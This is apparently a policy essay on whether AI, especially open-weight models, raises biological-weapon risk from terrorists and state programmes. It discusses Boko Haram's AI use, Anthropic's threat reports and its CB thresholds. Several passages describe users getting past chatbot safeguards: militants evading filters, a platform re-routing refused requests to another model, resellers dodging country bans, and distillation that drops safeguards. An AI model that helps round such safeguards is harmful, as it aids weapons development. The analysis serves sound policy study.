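There is now direct evidence that at least one terrorist organisation uses AI for more than propaganda. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both of its main factions used AI for weapons, tactics and security, and adopted it faster than earlier research had suggested. The factions had specialised units and internal training for using AI, and members of Islamic State came to teach them in person.

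Juelich's findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that terrorists are too cautious to adopt new technology. Others share that idea. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, for example, Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke criticise the habit of treating extremists as quick and skilled adopters. But Juelich's findings fit well with the idea that terrorists want reliable weapons. One former fighter told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Boko Haram used AI to get better at things it already did, and Peter Bergen points out in CTC Sentinel that none of these uses involved weapons of mass destruction.

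The interviews record what 27 people remembered and chose to tell a researcher, and they can't establish whether AI made the attacks more successful. They also provide little evidence about open-weight models. ADF Magazine names ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek among the tools the militants used, all of which are available through an ordinary app, and reports that the militants got around some of the safeguards. It seems they did not need to run their own model to get help with explosives.

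A bombing in Delhi in November 2025 looks similar. Byman and Subrahmanian cite an Indian charge sheet that reportedly states that the main suspect had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about explosive rockets. They expect AI to make low-level attackers somewhat more competent, but not to greatly increase the number of sophisticated attacks.

Militants are also better educated than people often assume. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks on Western targets between 1993 and 2005. More than half had been to university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject. All the masterminds had degrees. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog later examined 335 terrorists of various ideologies and found that engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had been to university.

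Righetti's model includes engineers, though they are not virologists, among the 20 million science graduates. This group accounts for most of the added risk because AI raises their chance of making a virus from 1 per cent to 11 per cent. If these graduates are also overrepresented among terrorists, the risk is higher than it would be if ability and intent were unrelated. Righetti partly allows for this by assuming that science graduates are three times as likely to try as people without a science degree. The five attacks in Bergen's study are also among the most successful that jihadists have carried out, so the people behind them were probably more capable than most jihadists.

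The evidence on Boko Haram and on educated militants mainly concerns what terrorists could do if they tried. It gives some reason to think that someone who wanted a biological weapon would consider asking an AI model and would understand the answers, but little reason to think that more people want one. The record of organised groups supports Righetti's low rate of attempts much better than a rate of twenty a year, but there is hardly any record for isolated individuals.

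Governments could probably estimate this number better, because they know about plots that never became public. Righetti thinks security agencies have the best chance of narrowing it down. If they know of one serious would-be attacker every few years, even Righetti's estimate may be too high, but if they know of twenty a year, an estimate like Greenblatt's is more realistic.

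## What would a state programme gain from an open-weight model?

A government that wants a biological weapon can hire virologists, build them a laboratory and protect them from the police. It doesn't face most of the obstacles that would stop a lone attacker, so it needs a chatbot less. Among governments, those with good biologists but no leading AI model of their own have the most to gain. The United States and China have less to gain because they already have models at least as good as any open-weight one.

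### Training, stealing or copying a model instead

In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the best-known argument that release adds little for states. He argued that keeping models closed would not stop a government such as China's from getting them, because it is good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive and most technology companies are badly placed to prevent a theft. He thought wide release would help against small-scale attackers, because large institutions with more computing power could use the same models to keep them in check.

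Meta was then the leading American publisher of open-weight models, so the argument served its interests. A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious about open releases, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*. But his new concern was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and it doesn't weaken his point about theft.

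Security researchers agree with part of that point. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) lists about 38 ways to steal a model's weights and concludes that companies would need to invest much more over several years to protect them against the most capable attackers. Models have grown since 2024, but not enough to make theft impractical. The three trillion parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up between 1.5 and 6 terabytes, depending on the numerical precision, and fit on a portable hard drive.

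However, only a few governments have hackers good enough to steal a model. A government that steals one also has good reason to keep it to itself, whereas a published model is available to governments that could never have stolen it. The argument from theft therefore shows only that release adds little for the governments best able to steal models.

Another alternative is to copy a better model through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the better one's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese AI labs of doing this to Claude on a large scale and without permission. It attributes the largest campaign, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to Alibaba. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the exchanges contain little biology, and that the original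 model's safeguards don't carry over.

The companies Anthropic accuses are its competitors, so it has a commercial interest in stopping them. If its accusations are right, distillation also helps states other than the one where the copying takes place, because several of these companies publish their weights. Any government with the computers to run the copied models can eventually gain some of the capabilities of a closed American model.

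### What a private copy adds

A government that uses a model run by someone else has to trust the operator, and that trust can be misplaced even when the model is nominally open-weight. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. Two customers who thought they were using a Chinese model had their data sent to Anthropic, an American company, in this way. One was working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry, and its requests contained live passwords for a government database. The other, which Anthropic thinks probably belonged to the Chinese military, had loaded camera footage of a person under surveillance.

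A weapons programme could avoid this by downloading the weights and running them on its own machines. It could also train its copy on its own laboratory records, which it would never send abroad. A shared model might help scientists who are kept apart for secrecy, but the security service that separates them may not want any of them to be able to learn from the model what the others know.

The other reason to take states seriously is that a capable team can do more with a small improvement than a beginner can with a large one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that states gain less from AI in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialists, private data, automated laboratories and advanced facilities.

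Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a state programme's chance of finishing a project from 40 to 44 per cent and a beginner's from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. The programme gains four percentage points, 20 times the beginner's gain, even though its chance rises by only a tenth while the beginner's triples.

This conclusion rests on argument, because no published trial has compared teams like a state's with and without an open-weight model. The gain would also be smaller wherever something other than knowledge was holding the programme back. For example, an open-weight model would have done little about the rivalry between Soviet institutes or the loyalists whom Iraq put in charge of its scientists.

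### Leading, middle and isolated states

US intelligence agencies think that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical programmes, and Anthropic warned in August that unrestricted access to a frontier model could speed up such programmes. Those states differ greatly in what they could use instead of an open-weight model. The table sorts governments by their strength in AI, so Russia appears in the middle column despite being a great military power.

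| | Leading AI power | Middle power | Isolated state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | United States, China | Russia | North Korea |
| Could train a leading model | Yes | No | No |
| Could steal one | Yes | Probably | Perhaps |
| Could use a foreign closed model in disguise | Yes, but has little need to | Yes, at the risk of exposure | Yes, with more difficulty |
| Specialists and laboratories | Many | Many | Probably few |
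| Likely gain from open weights | Almost none | Largest | Large for knowledge, smaller for laboratory work |

A leading AI power can ask its own companies for a private copy of their best model, including one they haven't released, so Zuckerberg's argument works well for such a state. If anything, the state's weapons developers seem to want foreign closed models more than open ones. Anthropic describes a researcher in China, with links to the military's Academy of Military Sciences, who used Claude to build software for jamming radar and planning attacks on air defences. The researcher also had a model running on an internal network, but it evidently wasn't good or convenient enough to replace Claude.

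Russia can't train a model as good as the best American or Chinese ones, but it inherited many of the people and institutes of the Soviet weapons programme. Its intelligence services might steal a closed model, though they couldn't count on it, and they would have to steal a new one every few months to keep up. Without open weights, its scientists would have to use a weaker Russian model or a foreign AI service whose provider might be watching them. All three parts of the reply to Zuckerberg apply to a country in this position. They apply less to a middle power with good universities but no history of weapons work, since virologists need years to learn that work, as those at Vector did.

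An isolated state with few virologists has the most to learn from a chatbot. The closest evidence for such a state comes from the trials with novices, in which chatbots helped a lot with written questions but little in the laboratory. A government can give its staff years to practise, which no trial has done. But it would need laboratories, materials and enough advanced chips to run a large model, and sanctions make all of these harder to get.

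Even an isolated state might have alternatives to an open-weight model. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025, so they might be able to steal a model too. Anthropic also found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation software that worked without Claude by the time Anthropic closed the group's accounts. Rockets are very different from pathogens, and Anthropic doesn't call the group a state programme. But the case shows that people in one of the most isolated places in the world could get useful engineering help from a closed model, though that help did not guarantee a working weapon.

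### Five biology projects that used Claude

The best public evidence on state-linked scientists comes from the same threat report, which Anthropic published in September 2026. It describes five biology projects whose users got round the company's ban on access from certain countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and says no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

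| Project | Apparent users | Military or state link | What the filters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry | Virologists using an unauthorised platform | Work planned at a military research institute | Blocked the requests for help with a grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher at a credible institution | None stated | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
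| How poxviruses evade the immune system | One customer of an unauthorised reseller | State-associated disease laboratory | Let the work through |
| Venom toxins, with the stated aim of finding medicines | A researcher | State-supported programme | Let most of the work through |
| Redesigning toxins | A researcher | National research programme | Let most of the work through |

The chikungunya project is the most worrying because it involved the military institute and gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May and told the authorities and other AI companies, but the operator was back within days. The research continued, and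 Claude later helped edit some of its written results.

In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks and probably had access to the virus. But the filters stopped the stronger models from helping, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones had mostly provided clerical help with planning, data analysis and writing. The poxvirus user got much more help from Claude Opus 5, a far stronger model, which wrote a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. The filters allowed this because the stated goal was to understand how to weaken the virus.

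Anthropic says it can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical areas where the same work can lead to a medicine or a weapon, and it does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. In the last case, the researcher told Claude to keep the identity of a toxin vague in progress reports. That looks suspicious, but scientists also have innocent reasons to be discreet about unpublished work. The scientists themselves may not know what their work is for. Most researchers at the Soviet Union's Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

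Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversaries, and the results were also less alarming than the five cases. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The filters let most of the toxin work through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, and these users were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic concluded that it should offer its strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells such a service, but it is hard to see what else would work against an expert with a plausible story.

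### What the five cases say about open-weight models

These cases are good evidence of demand. Scientists at state institutions went to considerable trouble to use an American closed model when they could have downloaded a Chinese open-weight model that was only months behind. Either the closed model was still noticeably better for their work, or using it through a reseller was easier than running a large model themselves. Either way, open-weight models had not yet replaced closed ones for these users.

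The chikungunya case also shows that a refusal from one company may only send the user to another. Anthropic doesn't say whether the competitor's model was open-weight. If it was, the case would be direct evidence that open models undermine the filters on closed ones, but if it was a closed model with weaker filters, the case would show that standards are uneven among companies.

These cases cannot show how many state programmes use open-weight models privately, because Anthropic only sees people who use Claude. The sample probably over-represents ordinary state-funded scientists, since a disciplined secret weapons programme would avoid an American company's servers. There was also no comparison group, so we cannot tell how far the projects would have got without Claude. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

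Anthropic learned about the military institute from a blocked request. If the same scientists had used their own copies of an open-weight model, the company would have had nothing to report. The model's answers would have been somewhat worse, but the scientists' plans would have stayed secret.

### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for models that help with known chemical and biological weapons, and a higher one, CB-2, for novel weapons. In the version that *CB Threat Models* summarises, a model would reach CB-2 if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, to obtain and use weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. CB-2 is about how destructive the weapons could be, whereas CB-1 is mainly about more people being able to obtain them.

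Anthropic's judgements about CB-2 became less confident during 2026. Zhang reports that in February the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help state programmes. In June, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.

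Two months later Anthropic changed the threshold. To meet it, a model now has to "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise rather than "significantly help", according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. (The title refers to a separate lapse in the company's safeguards.) A model can therefore help an attacker significantly and still fall below the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worried about looking only at that one.

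The change matters particularly for states. The new wording fits governments that lack world-class experts well, because they need a substitute for them. But a government that already employs such experts would benefit from a model that made them faster without replacing them.

Anthropic's tests also measure speed. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either, partly because of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on a difficult scientific problem. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

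But no report so far has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, even though at least one team was made up of subject experts. The model was still poor at judging which technical details mattered, and it overestimated how new its ideas were. It seems to help experts produce a weak plan much faster. A state programme with years to spend could use that speed to examine and discard many weak plans, but a 16-hour exercise can't test this.

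Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold but was not convinced that this kind of testing would catch a sudden improvement in advance. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous version, pointed out that Anthropic depends heavily on exercises with people. As far as the reviewers knew, the company had last added an automated test for CB-2 in May.

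All of these models are closed, but open-weight models follow them. If open-weight models trail by three to eight months in biology, as they do in general ability, one comparable to Opus 4.6 should have appeared between May and October 2026, and one comparable to Mythos 5 would appear between September 2026 and February 2027. A moderately resourced state programme may therefore already be able to run a model about as capable as Opus 4.6, privately and without safeguards. However, the lag in biology may be longer, and in February Anthropic said only that it could not rule out that Opus 4.6 could help such attackers, which is much weaker than finding that it could. Anthropic did judge that Mythos 5 could help them, so an open-weight equivalent of that model would be more serious.

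### Biological design tools and the higher ceiling

A state programme can also download many of the biological design tools that might make more harmful weapons possible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an assessment of 57 leading tools. The assessors classed some as potentially dangerous, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. They found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, so developers were apparently not restricting access to the more dangerous ones.

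Design tools favour states over lone attackers more than chatbots do. A design is only a prediction until somebody makes the molecule or organism and tests it, and most predictions about living things need many rounds of correction. A government laboratory can do that work, but a lone attacker who downloads the same tool has no good way of telling which designs are right.

Some developers leave dangerous material out of their training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all the main branches of life, excluded viruses known to infect people. Other researchers later gave the model a modest ability to recognise variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity. This takes expertise and suitable data, so leaving material out probably protects better against amateurs than against states.

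Researchers used the AI model Evo and its successor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, based on one small, well-studied virus of this kind. Sixteen of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. Earlier tools had designed only parts, such as single proteins.

These viruses can't infect people, and designing one that could would be much harder. The researchers started from a very simple virus, and another team found that Evo 2's working designs stayed close to known sequences. A dangerous new human virus would have to reproduce in human cells, spread between people and cause serious disease, and being new gives it none of those abilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports no known published study in which AI designed a novel human pathogen that researchers then showed to work. A secret programme wouldn't publish such a study, but it would have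 far fewer scientists than open research does, so it is unlikely to be far ahead.

The distinction between chatbots and design tools is also fading, as Sandbrink predicted. Working on its own, Claude has designed new proteins that bound to their targets in laboratory tests. An open-weight chatbot that could do the same would be especially useful to a government with laboratories but few people who can use the specialised tools.

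## Would more capable states use biological weapons?

Better AI makes a state programme more dangerous only if the government wants to use its weapons or loses control of them. Few governments have wanted to use biological weapons, and none today seems likely to release a pandemic virus on purpose. Secret attacks on individuals, crops or livestock are more plausible, and a contagious virus could escape from a weapons laboratory. These judgements are uncertain because governments hide their programmes well and foreign intelligence agencies have often been wrong about them.

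### What the US government says about four states

In April 2025, the US State Department (2025) made accusations against four countries in its latest report on whether other countries comply with arms control treaties. The accusations vary considerably in strength.

| State | US finding | Some of the public detail behind it | What the state has declared under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme | Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of closing it, and is renovating a military virus institute | Files every year, but has never listed its military sites |
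| North Korea | Has an offensive programme | It can produce bacteria, viruses and toxins, and can edit genes | Filed once, in 1990, to say it had nothing to report |
| Iran | Has not given up the intention to develop agents | Universities linked to the military do research with possible weapons uses | Two filings since 2011, both incomplete |
| China | Recent research raises concerns, and the fate of an old programme is unknown | Research organisations study marine toxins for the military | Files every year, but has never mentioned the old programme |

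The State Department counts something as a programme only if a country's leaders have approved an effort to get or keep biological agents for use as weapons. It thinks Iran could turn its legitimate research into a way of making lethal agents if its leaders asked, but it doesn't know whether they have ordered anyone to keep that option open. So Iran may have the ability without the programme. (This finding covers 2024. In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, US intelligence agencies said they were monitoring what Iran had done since.)

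The agencies' annual threat assessment is mostly about what states are able to do. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* quotes its main sentence, that China, North Korea and Russia "probably maintain the knowledge and capability" to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins. Many countries with a vaccine industry have much of that knowledge. Because the sentence lists China with two states that the State Department accuses of running programmes now, a hurried reader could mistake it for the same accusation against China.

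The agencies also think North Korea is still pursuing contagious pathogens, as Russia and China did in the past. They judge that most states with chemical or biological programmes built them for limited purposes such as targeted killings, though some have kept or expanded large-scale capabilities for the battlefield. Because the agencies group chemical and biological weapons together here, we can't tell how much of that expansion is biological.

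The State Department mentions AI only when discussing China, which it says can "probably" use publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications. This is also a statement about ability, not evidence that anyone in China has done so, and "publicly available" could mean a closed chatbot as easily as an open-weight model.

### The denials, and how much they are worth

Russia and North Korea deny having a programme. Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called the American claims "far-fetched speculations", according to the state news agency TASS. Another Russian diplomat said that Russia would not use biological weapons, according to an AFP story carried by MalaysiaNow (2022). The Korea Post quotes a North Korean institute that called the accusation "groundless" and an excuse for sanctions. Iran has told other treaty members that it has no biodefence programme,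 only "some defensive studies".

A government would say all this whether it was innocent or guilty. Russia's denials deserve less weight than most because of its statements in 1992. In April, President Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the Soviet Union had run a weapons programme. Months later a directorate of his own defence ministry insisted that all such work had stopped in 1975, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Rejects Germ Charges*. Russia has since made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme.

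But the US government doesn't publish much evidence either. The 2020 edition of the State Department's report offered little, according to the Federation of American Scientists' critique, *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*. Zakharova made the same complaint about the 2021 edition, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reports. They have a point, since a country might renovate a military virus institute for defence as well as for attack. The State Department may have better secret evidence, but outsiders can't judge it.

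The accusation against Russia has the strongest public evidence. The Soviet Union hid its programme for decades, and the main military sites are still closed to outsiders. The case against North Korea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The *North Korea Biological Overview* from NTI, a US nonproliferation organisation, says there is "no definitive information" about the programme's status. Nobody has shown publicly that Iran or China has an active programme.

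### A treaty without inspectors

All four countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, as do nearly all others. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, counts 189 members and points out that no independent body has the job of inspecting them.

Inspection would be hard in any case because whether a biological agent is legal under the treaty depends on what its owner intends to do with it. The first article prohibits agents "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or other peaceful justification. A vaccine developer and a weapons scientist may grow the same organism with the same equipment, so an inspector who found it would still have to work out why it was there.

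Members have promised to exchange declarations about their research every year, in place of inspections. A little over 110 members, about three in five, did so in 2024. China has filed every year since 1989, but according to the State Department it has never named the two sites where it once produced biological weapons.

China told the United Nations in 2025 that it wants a legally binding agreement on verification. Diplomats spent years negotiating one before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The political scientist Tristan Volpe, whom Cross and Carus cite, puts biotechnology in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspections would have to be very intrusive and expensive and might still miss violations. That is a good reason to doubt that inspections would settle the accusations. But they could make a large programme harder to hide, because it needs more buildings, staff and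 equipment than a small one.

### Why few governments have wanted these weapons

Cross and Carus argue that scientific progress is unlikely to start a biological arms race, because states choose weapons mainly for their usefulness and biological weapons have not been very useful. Armies would have used them in war if they had found them valuable, but only Japan has done so on a large scale. France, Britain and the United States gave them up and relied on nuclear weapons.

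Only one country has used nuclear weapons, in one war, but a nuclear arsenal is still useful because it deters enemies who know it exists. A government with biological weapons has to hide them, because owning them is illegal and would do it serious political harm, so it can't use them to threaten anyone openly or gain prestige. Secrecy also makes it hard for rivals to compare their strength, as countries did when they counted battleships or missiles. There is often no stockpile to count anyway, because large biological programmes mostly rely on factories that would start production in a war.

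Cross and Carus conclude that new technology doesn't by itself make governments want biological weapons. The life sciences have advanced enormously, yet the number of states that analysts believe are pursuing these weapons is at an all-time low. Covid-19 has probably discouraged governments further, because it showed that nobody can control a pandemic once it starts.

They make an exception for small secret operations, such as assassinations, sabotage and attacks on an enemy's crops or livestock. An attacker can plausibly deny these, and the victim may not realise there was an attack. The known assassinations of this kind all used toxins, which can't cause an epidemic.

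However, they also found that several programmes began because an influential scientist, such as Shiro Ishii in Japan or Wouter Basson in South Africa, persuaded the government that biological weapons were possible. These advocates had only vague ideas about military use, and in some programmes the search for a purpose began only after work had started. If a government can begin a programme without a good reason, the lack of one is weaker protection than it first appears. A scientist with a capable AI model might find it easier to make an impressive case.

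### Usefulness or taboo

Other scholars, such as Michelle Bentley, attribute the restraint to a taboo, a widely shared feeling that using disease as a weapon is abhorrent. Cross and Carus accept that the taboo discourages states from having a programme, but think the weapons' limited usefulness explains more of the restraint. Governments are happy to renounce a weapon they consider nearly useless, especially if they get diplomatic credit for it. Although states have arguably challenged the norm more in recent years, analysts have seen no rise in the number of programmes.

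Russia's use of chemical weapons suggests that states might also use biological weapons if they found them useful. Treaties and strong norms prohibit both, but US intelligence agencies say that Russian forces have used chemicals in thousands of attacks in Ukraine since 2022. The norm evidently didn't hold once commanders found a banned weapon useful. The agencies do expect Russia to keep respecting the norm against large-scale use, unless the war changes significantly.

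The evidence about the number of programmes is less persuasive, because a government that lost its scruples about biological weapons would start its programme in secret.

This argument matters for AI. A taboo might hold even if biological weapons worked well, but if governments hold back mainly because the weapons don't work well, they may stop holding back once AI or some other technology improves them. The stronger Cross and Carus's argument about usefulness is, the more seriously we have to take that possibility.

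### Could technology make them useful?

Some analysts, including those at the Council on Strategic Risks, a research group in Washington, rank state programmes as the greatest biological danger. Cross and Carus name several authors, including Yassif and colleagues (2023) and Brockmann and colleagues (2019), who worry that advances in biotechnology, AI and robotics will make biological weapons more attractive. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) of RAND warn in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* that AI could enable "more-sophisticated or destabilizing" capabilities for states as well as non-state actors.

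Armies disliked the old biological weapons because they were unpredictable, spoiled in storage and might harm the side that used them. The strongest reason to worry about more capable states is that they might develop weapons with fewer of these faults, such as ones that commanders could control, that affected only the intended target, or that looked like a natural outbreak. Military planners take this possibility seriously. The US Army has a strategy to be ready to fight and win "in a bio-contested environment" by 2035, according to *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* (Tucker, 2026). But armies also prepare for things that never happen, so the strategy is weak evidence of what any enemy intends.

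In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) think that discussion of unconventional weapons has become "fantastical" and that nightmare scenarios are distorting policy. One practical reason to share their scepticism when a weapon is contagious is that generals would want proof that it behaved as its designers predicted, and they couldn't get that proof without risking an outbreak. Cross and Carus quote a Cambridge research centre that calls the step from design to real-world testing "a significant pinch point".

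Deniability and targeting look easier to improve than control over an epidemic. An agency that wants to kill one person without getting caught needs only a small amount of a toxin and doesn't have to predict how a disease will spread. So if AI makes biological weapons more useful, I expect it to help first with the small covert attacks that Cross and Carus already think are most likely. Those attacks could do serious political damage, but they would add little to expected deaths unless the agent was contagious.

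A weapon's usefulness also depends on how desperate a government is. Cross and Carus stress that intentions shift with coups, elections, changes of strategy and new threats. A regime that expects to fall within weeks may not care much about the norm against biological weapons or about what happens to its own people afterwards. It couldn't build a programme in that time, but it could use one it already had. The main reason to care about capability in states that have no wish to attack is that their intentions can change in a month, and they will still have whatever skills and open-weight models they have collected by then.

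### Fear of a rival's programme

A government might also start a programme because it believes an enemy has one. Malet (2021) and Emma and colleagues (2024) argue that this could lead to an arms race, because biological research is so ambiguous that each side can see a threat in the other's laboratories. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one country takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. Cross and Carus also respond to both works.

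Cross and Carus find little historical evidence that the security dilemma has driven biological programmes. The United States used poor intelligence about Germany to justify its wartime programme, but leading scientists already wanted one. Russia has falsely claimed for years that the United States runs secret weapons laboratories. *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (Leitenberg, 2021) gives a detailed chronology. Cross and Carus know of no country that has started a programme in response to these claims.

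They may be too confident here. By their own account, the Allies in the Second World War organised their programmes to be able to retaliate if Germany used biological weapons, though Germany was not ready to use them. US intelligence agencies assessed in 2026 that adversary states probably keep their chemical and biological programmes partly because they think the United States and its allies have such weapons. If that is right, mistaken fear is already helping to sustain programmes, even if it hasn't started an arms race.

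Russia told the United Nations in 2025 that alleged weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories was "a direct threat to our national security". The Kyiv Post notes that no independent international investigation has found evidence of a Ukrainian weapons programme. Nobody outside Moscow can be sure how many Russian officials believe their government's claim. But a claim that began as propaganda can still influence the officials who set research budgets, particularly if they are too junior to know its origin.

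Governments can also react to each other without building weapons. A government that fears an attack will probably expand its defensive research first, which adds laboratories and people who know how to handle dangerous organisms. Its rivals may suspect that this research is a cover for a weapons program and expand their own defensive research.

### Mass death without an order to attack

Ashish Jha, who coordinated the US response to Covid-19 under President Biden, told Axios that he worries most about "an accidental release from a deliberate program", not a state's decision to attack. (Jha has a commercial interest in the subject, having since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats.) Cross and Carus explain why a government wouldn't want to start a pandemic, but their argument does little to weaken Jha's concern, because an accident can happen in any laboratory that handles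 a contagious virus.

Even a small yearly risk of an accident adds up over a long programme. If a programme had a 0.2 per cent chance each year of an accident that started an epidemic (an illustrative figure), it would have about a 6 per cent chance over thirty years. Three such programmes would have a 16 per cent chance between them. A programme that makes toxins for assassinations would add almost nothing to this risk, so the danger depends heavily on how many states work on contagious agents. AI could raise the risk by giving scientists more promising ideas to test, though it might also help them avoid mistakes.

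The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak is still the clearest example of an accident at a weapons site. More recent incidents at civilian institutes show how hard it is for outsiders to learn what happened. In 2019 an explosion caused a fire at Vector, one of two places known to hold live smallpox virus. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists relayed official assurances that the accident involved no dangerous organisms. The Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026) reports that officials gave conflicting accounts when an employee of a Russian plague research institute died in 2026. Neither incident is evidence of weapons work. But a government with an illegal programme to hide would have even more reason to delay telling its neighbours about a leak, and that delay could prevent them from containing it.

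Insiders are another danger, as the anthrax letters showed if the FBI was right about who sent them. Someone who stole a contagious virus from a state laboratory would not have to make one, which is the step where most amateurs would fail.

Whole organisations can also disobey a leader. Cross and Carus mention that the SS worked on offensive biological weapons in Nazi Germany even though Hitler had explicitly forbidden it. So we may read a leader's intentions correctly and still not know what the country's security services are doing.

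A state could also give a biological weapon to a friendly militia or terrorist group. No such case is publicly known, and a government would have good reasons to refuse. It would lose control over when and where the group used the weapon, and it would face retaliation for an attack it hadn't chosen if investigators traced the weapon back. A state supplying a small amount of toxin for an assassination is more plausible than one supplying a virus that could spread back across its border.

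### How much can outsiders know?

Intelligence agencies missed the scale of the Soviet programme and believed Iraq had weapons that it turned out not to have. Biological programmes are hard to assess partly because spies and satellites may have little to see. Cross and Carus explain that special munitions, trained units, exercises and written doctrine may reveal a big military programme. A small covert one has few or none of these, and its research looks like any other biology. There is plenty of evidence about Taiwan's secret nuclear programme, but only undetailed reports that Taiwan may have had a biological one.

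When analysts lack direct evidence that a country wants biological weapons, they tend to infer it either from the country's past interest in them or from research that could have a military use. Cross and Carus criticise both inferences. The public case against Russia relies on the first, and the public cases against Iran and China rely on the second. The conclusions may still be right, but they are less certain than a list of four named countries suggests.

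Sceptics' claim that the number of programmes is at an all-time low has a similar problem. Cross and Carus's figure of ten programmes in the late 1970s draws on decades of defections, confessions and opened archives. The figure for today includes only what intelligence agencies can see now, and historians may later revise it upwards. If five governments had small programmes and the agencies had a 60 per cent chance of spotting each one, they would find all five only about 8 per cent of the time. So the number has probably fallen, but by less than it appears.

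The US government is also reorganising the offices that watch for these programmes. Intelligence Online's *Comment le renseignement américain s'attaque au défi des biotechnologies* (2026) reported in April that the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center was in its last weeks, while the intelligence agencies reorganised to cover biological threats better and to follow China's rapid progress in biotechnology. It is too early to tell whether the agencies will miss fewer weapons programmes as a result.

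The absence of large attacks is more reliable evidence than the count of programmes, because a mass attack is much harder to hide than a laboratory. It is good reason to think governments rarely want to use these weapons for mass killing. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of an accident, which depends on how many states are secretly working with contagious agents and how careful they are.

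## Is the fear of biological terrorism out of proportion?

Fear of biological terrorism is out of proportion if it attracts more attention or money than the probability and scale of the harm justify. People who think it is usually believe another danger deserves the money more, so their conclusion depends on which danger they compare it with. For example, a country could easily spend too much on bioterrorism compared with influenza but too little compared with car bombs.

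After 2001, the US government overreacted to what terrorists could do at the time. That doesn't show people worry too much now, because AI may be changing what terrorists can do.

### Probability neglect and dread

In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He thinks terrorists understand this and use it to cause more fear than the expected harm justifies.

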